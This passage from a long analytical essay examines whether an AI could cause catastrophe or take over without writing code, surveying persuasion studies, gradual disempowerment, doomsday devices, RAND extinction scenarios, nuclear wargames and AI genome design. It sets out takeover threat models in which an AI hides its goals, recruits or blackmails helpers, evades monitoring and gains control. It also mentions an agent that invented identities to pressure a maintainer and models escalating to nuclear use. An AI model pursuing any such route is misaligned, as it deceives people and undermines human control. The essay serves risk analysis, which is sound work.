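Kokotajlo's claims in the post are more modest than his later line about the chatbot. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly while defences improved too, and mainly worried that society would get somewhat worse at noticing and solving its problems, including AI. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

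In the comments on the post, Kokotajlo described a more extreme case, in which an AI persuades a group of people to do its bidding. Its soldiers, engineers and financial managers are all human, so to an outsider it looks as though one group of people is conquering the others. He would still call this an AI takeover. He added that the AI might not need goals, since people could use a persuasion tool on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs.

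One commenter objected that nobody could get people to devote themselves to something like paper clips through persuasion, because more attractive ideas would win. Kokotajlo agreed, but the objection only limits the goals an AI could promote openly. An AI that wanted more paper clip factories could hide that goal and campaign for jobs instead.

In 2021, Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, looked more closely at whether such persuasion is feasible. She doubted that a stranger could easily talk people into important changes in a short conversation, because evolution should have made humans hard for untrusted parties to manipulate. However, friends and partners probably influence people far more than strangers do, and an AI companion could spend months getting to know millions of people, which no human persuader can do. Barnes imagined a companion that, after some months, influenced its user's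 opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.

She guessed that persuasion as a separate problem was about a tenth as dangerous as AI with the wrong goals, but that perhaps a quarter of scenarios involving such AI would include society-wide persuasion. Kokotajlo replied that she had focused too much on exotic possibilities. He worried more about cheaper censorship and better propaganda. For instance, one censor with AI assistants could do the work of hundreds or thousands.

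To take power by talking, an AI would have to change what people believe, turn some of them into reliable helpers, use them to get money and positions of authority, and then make its control permanent. Researchers have mostly studied the first step.

### Changing minds

The largest experiments come from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

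The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinions by almost 12 points. Conversations with AI were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. Telling it to use facts and evidence added more, but the same version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time under that instruction, compared with 78% under others.

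The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would change someone's mind most. With its help, a small public model that had shifted opinions by about 6 points shifted them by about 9, roughly as much as an older version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could probably build a persuasive chatbot. Human researchers wrote the training software, and the chatbot only had to write replies.

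These experiments didn't show whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants chatted by text about one of ten British policy issues, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

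| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

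During eight hours of coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. They then made over 50% more factual claims, but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage could therefore shrink in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second, although the researchers tested only text. The results still aren't very reassuring, because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

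Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants in their later study, five to ten months after the conversations. Among this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

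A two-point effect that lasts most of a year after one 14-minute chat is still remarkable, and could matter in a close election. Nobody knows what a year of daily conversations would do. They might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the AI and stop listening. A companion that a user talks to every evening is closer to what Barnes had in mind than anything in these experiments.

### From agreement to obedience

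An AI that needs helpers has to get people to act, and changing their opinions may be the wrong way to do it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which models urged participants to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to another website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

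Supplying facts about the issue was the AI's best strategy for changing minds but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, while its signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find people who already support its stated cause than to convert opponents.

The 2026 study of expert persuaders also included a test with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more than those who had chatted about something neutral. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6p. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

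Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is very different from obeying an AI. A helper in a takeover might have to give up a job, break the law, and lie to friends, and keep doing so for years. None of the experiments measured sacrifices that large or sustained, and doing so ethically would be hard. The participants had also agreed to talk in return for payment. In ordinary life, most people would close the chat window, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be harder than choosing the right argument.

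An election campaign benefits from moving many people slightly, but an AI that needs helpers benefits more from a few devoted ones, so average effects are also an imperfect measure of its ability to recruit. Suppose that 500 million people talk to the same chatbot and it wins the complete loyalty of one in a million. It would have 500 followers, but an experiment with 77,000 participants would probably not include any of them. The users who spread GPT-4o's personas show that a chatbot can get some people to work for it, though mostly by posting text.

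The people who are easiest to recruit may not be very useful. An AI that wanted control of a laboratory, a bank or an army would need someone with access, and such people often have training in recognising manipulation and colleagues who check their work. In the 2026 experiments, the AI had a median of 14 minutes with someone who had no particular reason to distrust it. No published experiment of this kind has tested whether an AI can persuade a suspicious official to break the rules. In AISI's July incident, an open-source maintainer refused an agent's code despite pressure from identities the agent had invented, but one refusal doesn't show how often such attempts would work.

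An AI could also get people's help without making them believe in it, by paying them, blackmailing them, or giving each of them a task that looks harmless. Or it could be so useful that they follow its advice out of self-interest. For example, a politician who has won three elections with an AI's help has good reason to take its advice in the next one.

### Money, office and permanence

A text-only AI could get money by asking for donations, or by giving a human partner business advice in return for a share of the profits. The partner would hold the bank account. The AI could similarly gain political power through a human candidate who relied on it for speeches, strategy and eventually policy. None of this requires the AI to write a program, and some of it resembles what campaign consultants do now.

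The AI's advantage in the experiments was over humans working alone, but a rival campaign could use an equally persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power might then go to the companies that supply the AI, because they can decide which positions it will argue for. A few people could gain a lot of power this way, but it would become an AI takeover only if the companies lost control of their models, or if the models secretly favoured the same goals whichever campaign was using them.

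The last step, making control permanent, has the least evidence behind it. Voters throw out governments, and followers of charismatic leaders become disillusioned. Barnes described one way this might change. If people know that AI can manipulate them, they have a reason to listen only to an AI they already trust, and to let their children hear only that one. Each group could end up hearing no arguments from outside. In a dictatorship, there might be just one group. An AI adviser could also outlast the ruler and advise the next one, which would remove one of the usual occasions for change.

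An AI could gain power through persuasion, but it would have to keep persuading people for decades, and the best evidence so far is that a conversation loses most of its effect within a year. The AI would need to keep talking to people, so somebody would have to keep it running and connected. Until its followers include the people who run the data centres and the police, this is a serious obstacle, because a failed attempt would alert everyone else.

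### If the AI recruits a programmer

A programmer would be among the most useful people an AI could recruit, because the AI could explain what it needs and the programmer could write it. This could supply the missing code in every route covered so far.

Read strictly, the claim that an AI must be able to write code to cause a catastrophe is about the AI's own abilities. An AI that couldn't program but caused a catastrophe with a recruited programmer's help would be a counterexample. Defenders of the claim could object that the plan still needed code. But if a human recruit's code counts, the claim becomes "somebody must write code", and we can't infer from that whether an AI that can't program is safe.

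Weaker versions of the claim, such as that writing code would help an AI cause a catastrophe, are easier to defend. An AI that can't write its own attack program has to trust a human programmer, who is slow, has to be paid or convinced, and may tell somebody. The AI also has to judge the programmer's work, which is hard if it can't read code, though it could ask a second programmer to check the first. A catastrophe without AI-written code is therefore possible, but it would be slower and easier to discover. How much slower depends on how many programmers the AI can recruit, and large companies already direct thousands who have never met the chief executive.

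Since about 2025, the recruit hasn't needed to be an expert. A person with no technical training can ask a commercial coding agent for a program and pass it on, so the AI with the plan still doesn't have to write any code itself.

### A sentence that splits a society

An AI might also cause harm by dividing people instead of persuading them to take one side. In a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, a small advertising company trains a program to produce statements that cause as much controversy as possible. It produces "scissor statements", which seem obviously true to some people and obviously false to others. Neither side can believe that the other is sincere, and friends and colleagues who discuss such a statement become enemies. In his answer to Not Relevant, mruwnik suggested this as a doomsday device that would require the AI to produce only one sentence, with no further learning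 after its release.

The story is fiction, and Alexander offers no evidence that such sentences exist. It's a useful thought experiment because it removes several difficulties with recruiting people. The AI wouldn't need loyal helpers, repeated conversations or a long campaign, since its victims would harm each other.

The persuasion experiments are mild evidence against the scissor statement, which is a short, fixed text. Fixed texts worked considerably less well than conversations. Personal information helped only a little, which also suggests that people don't have hidden weak points that exactly the right words can reach. And AI outperformed human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so the same methods seem to work on people of many kinds, whereas in the story the same words drive two groups apart. But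 these researchers told their models to persuade, and a model told to divide people might find something the researchers had no reason to look for.

Kokotajlo mentioned suggestions that the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century. He thought that methods for dividing people would probably improve along with persuasion tools, and that democracies would suffer more from them than dictatorships. Barnes, however, found the evidence on social media mixed and thought it probably hadn't increased polarisation. Even if new media contributed to past wars, they did so over years and alongside many other causes, such as real disputes over land and religion, which is very different from a single sentence starting a war by itself.

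An AI would also need a way to find the divisive sentence. It might have to test thousands of candidates on real people and measure how angrily they argued, which existing advertising and survey software could do. Those trials would probably start the arguments early and draw attention to whoever was running them. Even if the sentence split a society into two hostile camps, the result would be an existential catastrophe only if the division led to a war that humanity never recovered from, or stopped people from dealing with some other danger. The second seems more likely, but a society that is bad at agreeing could fail in that way without any such sentence.

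### Power that people hand over

An AI could also gain power as people delegate more decisions to it, without a campaign to persuade them and possibly without seeking power. For example, a company might use an AI to choose its suppliers. At first, a manager approves each choice. The AI is nearly always right, and checking takes time. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, the company needs about 42 people reviewing them full-time, eight hours a day. A rival that skips the reviews can charge less. The manager starts to approve decisions in batches, and eventually the company lets the AI decide alone.

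In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen throughout the economy, culture and government until people have lost control of their future. They use "alignment" for societies as well as machines, and call an economy aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

People keep economies and governments serving their interests partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that economies and governments need people to function. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Businesses serve ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because businesses need their work. A government that depends on taxes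 from its citizens' work has a similar reason to keep its citizens reasonably content.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these reasons weaken. Wages stop being the main way money reaches people. A state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, and strikers have no leverage over an employer who can replace them with software. Each loss makes the next harder to prevent. For example, people might try to use government to protect their jobs, but companies that had grown rich on AI could spend money to influence the government and public opinion.

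Several things make the change hard to undo. Once people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and eventually nobody knows how to do the job without AI. A country that brought humans back would fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that supervisors could keep control by watching the AI closely. They think AI's work will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and cite a 2019 argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in support.

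In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, people stay well off through investments or state payments but no longer decide what the economy is for, and most of its activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Whether a comfortable life without influence is an existential catastrophe depends partly on values, but if it is permanent, it fits the usual definition because humanity has lost the ability to choose its future.

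*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a version of this path as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, replaces people in their jobs, and leaves them unable to pay for what they need to survive. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. This makes it hard to prevent by testing individual models, since each might do exactly what its owner asked. The flowchart organises a scenario but does not measure how likely any of the steps are.

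### Would people stop it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks that people would be far less passive than they are in gradual scenarios. He accuses these scenarios of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society simply adapts. He grants that they improve on older accounts of AI risk by accounting for the economy, politics and culture, but objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, harm also produces opposition, such as protests, strikes, new parties and laws.

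Expectations matter too, because people who believe that AI will make them powerless may act long before it does. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He also borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Some countries might walk through and others refuse, so he expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse.

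The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that the pressures in each part of society spread to the others and weaken the means of resistance. But they argue from incentives, which don't determine how a frightened electorate will behave. People have often made large sacrifices to stop something they hated.

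The disagreement is therefore about timing. People can resist through strikes and votes as long as employers need their labor and governments need their consent. If they resist when AI can do a tenth of all jobs, they will probably have plenty of power to slow it down. If growth and generous state payments keep them content until AI can do nearly all jobs, employers and governments may no longer need their cooperation. The prosperous scenario is more worrying in this respect because it gives people less reason to act early.

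Competition between countries makes Jedlička's branching future less reassuring. A country that refuses to hand decisions to AI might keep its people in control but become poorer and militarily weaker than its neighbours. It could then give in, or its neighbours could force it to. A treaty or a shared scare might instead lead several powerful countries to hold back together. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance makes the future safe. He thinks the worst disruptions may come from conflict over AI that people expect but nobody has built yet. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

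Another weakness in the argument is that the AI systems have owners. If the systems do what their owners want, the owners gain the power that everyone else loses. That would be terrible for most people, but humans would still be in control. For humanity to lose control, the owners must also become unable to change course, perhaps because any owner who overruled the AI would lose out to competitors who didn't. This seems plausible for a company in a crowded market, but less so for a government with a monopoly on force or a company with no competitors left.

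### The software that connects the AI

An AI that picks suppliers needs engineers to build a harness that shows it prices and places its orders. The AI may write only one word, such as "approve".

As with the recruited programmer, the AI doesn't have to be able to write the software itself. Here it doesn't have to deceive or persuade anyone either, because the companies that want to use the AI have a strong incentive to supply the harness, and their engineers build it as part of their normal work. If the harness counted as code the AI needs, then every AI would need code, even one that only gives gardening advice, and needing code would no longer distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

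A better argument for the importance of code starts from the AI that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, which can replace people in nearly all intellectual work. Programming is intellectual work, so an AI that could run a hospital, a court and a ministry but couldn't learn to program would be very odd. If such systems did exist, and no other AI could program either, companies would still need human programmers to connect the AI to each new task and repair those connections. The programmers could go on strike, and companies would have to take their demands seriously.

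That would preserve some human influence, but only for programmers, who are a small profession. Everyone else would have lost their leverage in the same way as before, and would have to hope that the programmers used theirs for everyone's benefit. Programmers at competing companies would also face the same pressure as the managers, since anyone who refused to connect the AI to one more decision could lose the work to someone who agreed.

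## Weapons and doomsday devices

A terrible enough weapon has to work only once, whereas an AI that gained power through persuasion or delegated decisions would have to keep it for years. Mruwnik relied on this difference in the 2022 thread, when Not Relevant asked for an example of an existential catastrophe in which the AI never generates code. Mruwnik argued that an AI that can't write code would be "a 1 shot type of thing", because its makers would have to give it every tool in advance. Mruwnik couldn't think of any way for such an AI to take control, but thought it might still set off a doomsday device, which does its harm once released and doesn't have to learn much. The examples were a comet steered into Earth, a virus that sterilises everyone, and the scissor statement, a sentence that splits a society.

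If this is right, an AI needs to write code to take over, but not to cause an existential catastrophe of some other kind.

### Fixed tools and single attempts

Mruwnik assumes that an AI that can't make new tools gets only one attempt. That fits an ordinary computer virus, which can only follow the steps its author wrote. Today's agents also have a fixed set of tools unless they program new ones, and their weights usually stay the same while they work, but they see the result of each action before they choose the next. If a supplier turns down an order, an agent can reword it or write to another supplier, and it can keep trying for days without writing a program. Even with only a web browser, an agent can use nearly any online service, including many that its developers never thought about.

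An AI that doesn't write code still can't make new tools. That could be a serious handicap, since the models that beat AISI's hardest simulated network built or repaired their own tools, but the AI can keep trying.

A better reason to expect only one attempt is that anyone who tries to release a doomsday weapon and fails has probably revealed the plan, and people would do everything they could to prevent a second attempt. An AI that programs brilliantly would face the same problem, though it could write simulations to rehearse with, which might make its one attempt more likely to succeed.

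So mruwnik hasn't shown that an AI couldn't take control without writing code. The suggestion about doomsday devices doesn't depend on the faulty assumption, because a device that needs no learning would be just as useful to an AI that can make many attempts.

### Kahn's machine and the steered asteroid

In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, the American strategist Herman Kahn described the classic doomsday machine, a hypothetical device deep underground whose only function is to destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would trigger it if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Kahn used the example to show what is wrong with judging a deterrent only by how well it frightens the enemy, and he did not recommend building such a machine. He objected that if it failed to deter an attack, it would kill too many people too automatically.

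Kahn's computer only has to count to five. Getting the device built is harder, so an AI that wanted one would need to persuade or deceive a government far more than it would need to program. The device would also need more weapons than any country has now. The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet* reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told a panel that today's nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction. He added that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might do so, "if it really wanted to".

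Kahn's machine is meant to threaten people, so mruwnik's distinction between doomsday devices and taking control is hard to maintain. If people believed an AI could set off such a device, the AI might get much of what it wanted just by asking, without writing code or even using the device. However, people would have a very strong reason to disarm it, and the AI would keep its power only as long as they couldn't.

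The idea behind Mruwnik's comet goes back to at least 1994, when the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* that any technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Because large natural impacts are so rare, they thought misuse might be the greater danger. NASA tested a basic version of the technology in 2022, when its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. DART was a harmless example of a one-shot device, because engineers had written its steering software in advance and the software had to work only once.

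An object 10 kilometres wide, roughly the size of the one that wiped out the dinosaurs, has about 240,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. If it were equally dense, the same push would change its speed by only 1/240,000 as much. Steering it into Earth would take an enormous space programme and probably decades, and astronomers could watch it happen. The comet is a poor example for now because nobody has built anything like a fleet of spacecraft that could move such objects. An AI that already ran such a fleet might need no new code to aim an object at Earth.

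The sterilising virus would also require more continued effort than it first appears. It would have to reach almost everyone, including people who live in remote places or go into hiding. After births stopped, people already alive would have decades to look for a treatment, and an AI that wanted the plan to work would have to keep stopping them throughout that time.

### Three ways to kill everyone

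Michael Vermeer of RAND, where Kahn once worked, concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how he and two others, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and changes to the climate.

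Nuclear war failed the test by a wide margin. The team calculated that there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's farmland. Even if an AI chose the targets that would burn most, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team was more worried about engineered disease, which it thought could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

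The team didn't think ordinary global warming could cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report adds that it's unclear how AI would help cause it.

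Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, but didn't ask which of them require code. The rough answers below are based on the evidence from the other routes.

| What the AI would need | Would it have to write new code? | What could do the work instead |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | No | Training that goes wrong, or a person who types the instruction |
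| Control of key physical systems | Probably, if the owners defend them well | Owners who hand over control, or staff who follow the AI's directions |
| Human help, and concealment | Not to persuade people, but perhaps to hide from monitoring software | Accomplices and cover stories |
| Survival without people | Almost certainly | Robots and software that people built beforehand, or another AI |

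In most of the other routes, human helpers are the easiest substitute for code the AI writes itself, but they can't fill that role when they are dying. An AI would then have to keep power stations and data centres running while the societies that built them collapsed, and it would face problems that nobody had written software for. According to The Sociable, the report says the infrastructure AI depends on now "would almost certainly shut down". Programming ability is therefore probably harder to replace here than at any other step.

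An AI that didn't care about its own survival could avoid this problem, but only with a device that needed no follow-up. The gases come closest, because they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The Sociable lists only three minimum requirements for this scenario, and survival without people is not among them: organising large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealing the activity, and having the goal of extinction. Running a chemical industry mostly takes money, contracts, workers and existing industrial software, so this may be the RAND scenario in which an AI could most easily do without writing code. But the AI would need many factories and probably years of production. It would have to hide the factories' purpose from thousands of workers and the gases from scientists who monitor the air.

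The team examined the three methods separately but acknowledged that an attacker might combine them. A disease wouldn't need to be as deadly if something else then killed the survivors. Even if nothing did, a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND's standard was too demanding, since those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that had gained control by similar means could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone.

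A commenter replied, fairly, that RAND had deliberately asked a narrow question. But an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent loss of control in which most people survive, so RAND's result doesn't rule one out. The Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks, because the Germans already had an army in the country and the occupation ended after five years. An AI would need something that could do what that army did, and its control would have to last.

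### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately use AI models in its decisions about these weapons. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, with political messages or false technical data. Or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons, most likely through computer networks.

An AI could give advice or send political messages using words alone. To fake a warning system's data or take over the weapons, it would usually have to break into some of the world's best-guarded systems, which would probably require new code. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that the full report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, though it doesn't expect either to cause extinction.

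In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries in simulated crises. On each day of the simulation, the models chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. In rare cases, they launched nuclear weapons.

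*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a similar experiment with three newer models. The models played against each other in 21 nuclear crises, and in 95% of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. When a model was losing, it sometimes reduced the violence but never gave in.

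The models didn't need to write any code for this. They only had to choose an action and explain it.

But these simulations provide little evidence about what a real government would do. The models played leaders, whereas an AI adviser would have to convince a person who could ignore it. The researchers put nuclear strikes on the list of options, nobody could die, and a model may treat such an exercise as a story that should have a dramatic event. People also behave differently in a game than in a real crisis, so *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts who played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed considerably with the details of the scenario.

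The simulations show that language models will recommend nuclear use under some conditions, even though their developers train them to avoid causing harm. The danger depends mostly on how much a leader trusts the AI and how little time there is to question its advice. A leader could read a chatbot's advice and order a launch, even if Noah Smith was right in 2023 that nobody would let a chatbot's text trigger one directly. The result could be the worst disaster in history, though according to RAND's analysis humanity would most likely survive it.

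### Genomes written by AI

Some AI models can design living things but can't write programs. Evo 1 and Evo 2 are genome language models, which learned from DNA sequences instead of English sentences and output strings of genetic letters. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025) used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*. CAS, a scientific information service, reports that the researchers made nearly 300 of the designs and that 16 produced working viruses.

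The purpose was medical. A mixture of the new viruses killed *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus the designs were based on. *The first generative design of complete viral genomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the researchers excluded viruses that infect people.

A genome is code in the sense that a cell follows its instructions, but it isn't a computer program. Evo therefore shows that an AI that can't write software can still design something that works in the physical world and even reproduces. Evo has no goals of its own, so it would be a tool for anyone who wanted to misuse it.

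These designs are still a long way from a weapon that could threaten humanity. Bacteriophages have tiny genomes, yet about 19 of every 20 designs failed. King and colleagues point out that a single mutation can stop even the simplest genome from working. Longer genomes are much harder because, as CAS explains, the number of designs that researchers have to build and test rises far faster than the computing cost. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) notes that a sequence can look convincing and still not work as a living thing.

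The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then tested. This is only mildly reassuring, since anyone who had done it might not publish. Someone with laboratory skills still has to turn a genetic sequence into a virus, but the review warns that the gap between design and production is narrowing as laboratories automate more of their work.

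### Can AI teach the laboratory skills?

General chatbots might help people who lack those skills. Noahpinion cites a difficult written test of laboratory troubleshooting on which virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8%. But someone with the right answer may still be unable to carry it out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five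 tasks that stood in for the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but that difference could also have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The chatbots often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

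The AI may still have made a difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of people without AI to finish and about 40% of those with it. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the data were consistent with anything from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

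The trial is also out of date, because it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, partly because later systems include specialised biology tools and could connect to automated equipment. But the trial was also easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find materials, set up equipment or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore suggests that a mid-2025 chatbot helped novices somewhat, but didn't make many of them competent virologists.

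### What Noah Smith thinks code adds

Noah Smith's change of mind could seem to support the claim that an AI needs to write code to cause a catastrophe. In his 2026 essay, he says that the ability to write programs "opens up the door" to scenarios beyond a chatbot helping people do something bad.

Smith worries most about a terrorist who gets past an AI's safeguards and has it write two programs. The first is a simulation that designs a hundred extremely dangerous viruses. The second hacks into every virology laboratory on the planet, where robots do the work by then, and has them produce and release the viruses. Smith says he isn't a biology expert and doesn't know whether this is possible.

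The first program may be the easier one to replace. Evo produces genetic designs without writing a simulation, although it has designed nothing like the viruses Smith imagines. A simulation wouldn't remove the need for testing either. When Smith asked GPT-5.2 about his scenario, it answered that AI "doesn't replace the need for experimental validation" yet. A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence, but most of the bacteriophage designs failed, which also suggests that testing is still needed.

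The second program would be much harder to do without. A terrorist who couldn't hack the laboratories would need accomplices in many of them, any of whom might go to the police. In this scenario, code lets one person do what would otherwise take a large and very loyal organisation.

Smith also describes a scenario of sabotaged farm machinery. He expects AI to write nearly all of the machines' software before long, while people gradually lose the skill to repair it. He ranks this threat below bioterrorism because several companies make AI, so people could probably use another company's model to fix the damage.

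Smith's essay supports the claim that writing code makes catastrophe easier and opens up more ways to cause one, but he never says that an AI must write code to be dangerous. Even in 2023, he thought a chatbot might teach people how to destroy themselves, for example by educating bioterrorists.

### When a person uses the design

Smith's terrorist chooses the goal and starts the attack, so this isn't an AI takeover, even though the AI does much of the work. Misusing a genome from Evo would be even further from an AI takeover, because Evo only completes sequences. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI gets an unsuspecting person to mix proteins in a beaker. The AI is the one acting in that case, because the plan is its own and the person doesn't know about it.

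A catastrophe could also happen without any human or AI intending one, even if the AI had no goals at all. For example, a model might give bad advice to a leader who trusted it during a nuclear crisis.

Not Relevant's original claim was about takeover, in which the AI acts for itself, so it probably wasn't meant to cover people who use an AI's designs. The later, broader challenge left open who had to be responsible. Mruwnik also raised misuse in the thread, suggesting that people be shown that even "totally dumb AI is dangerous", especially when some groups will try to create harmful AI. Not Relevant agreed with the general approach.

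The narrow reading of the claim covers only AI takeover, so a plague that a terrorist made from an AI's design would not refute it. But the narrow claim doesn't show whether it's safe to give people an AI that can't program, because a user can supply the goal, the laboratory and the computer programs. When something goes wrong, the user can also describe what happened and ask the AI what to try next.

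## What withholding the ability to write code would achieve

Code makes several routes to catastrophe easier, so a developer might try to build a powerful AI that can't program. In the thread under Not Relevant's 2022 post, AprilSR predicted that a reasonably general AI would "end the world eventually", even with "no direct code experience", if people kept "throwing optimization power" into it, which roughly means training it to be better at reaching goals.

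AprilSR gave no argument for this, but it could be true for two reasons. A capable enough AI might pick up programming anyway, in which case withholding code would only delay the problem. Or the AI might stay unable to program and use persuasion, delegated power or weapons instead. Experiments on small models provide quite a lot of evidence about whether an AI would pick up programming. Nobody can measure how dangerous the other routes are, but it's possible to work out how much the answer matters.

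### What a model loses without code

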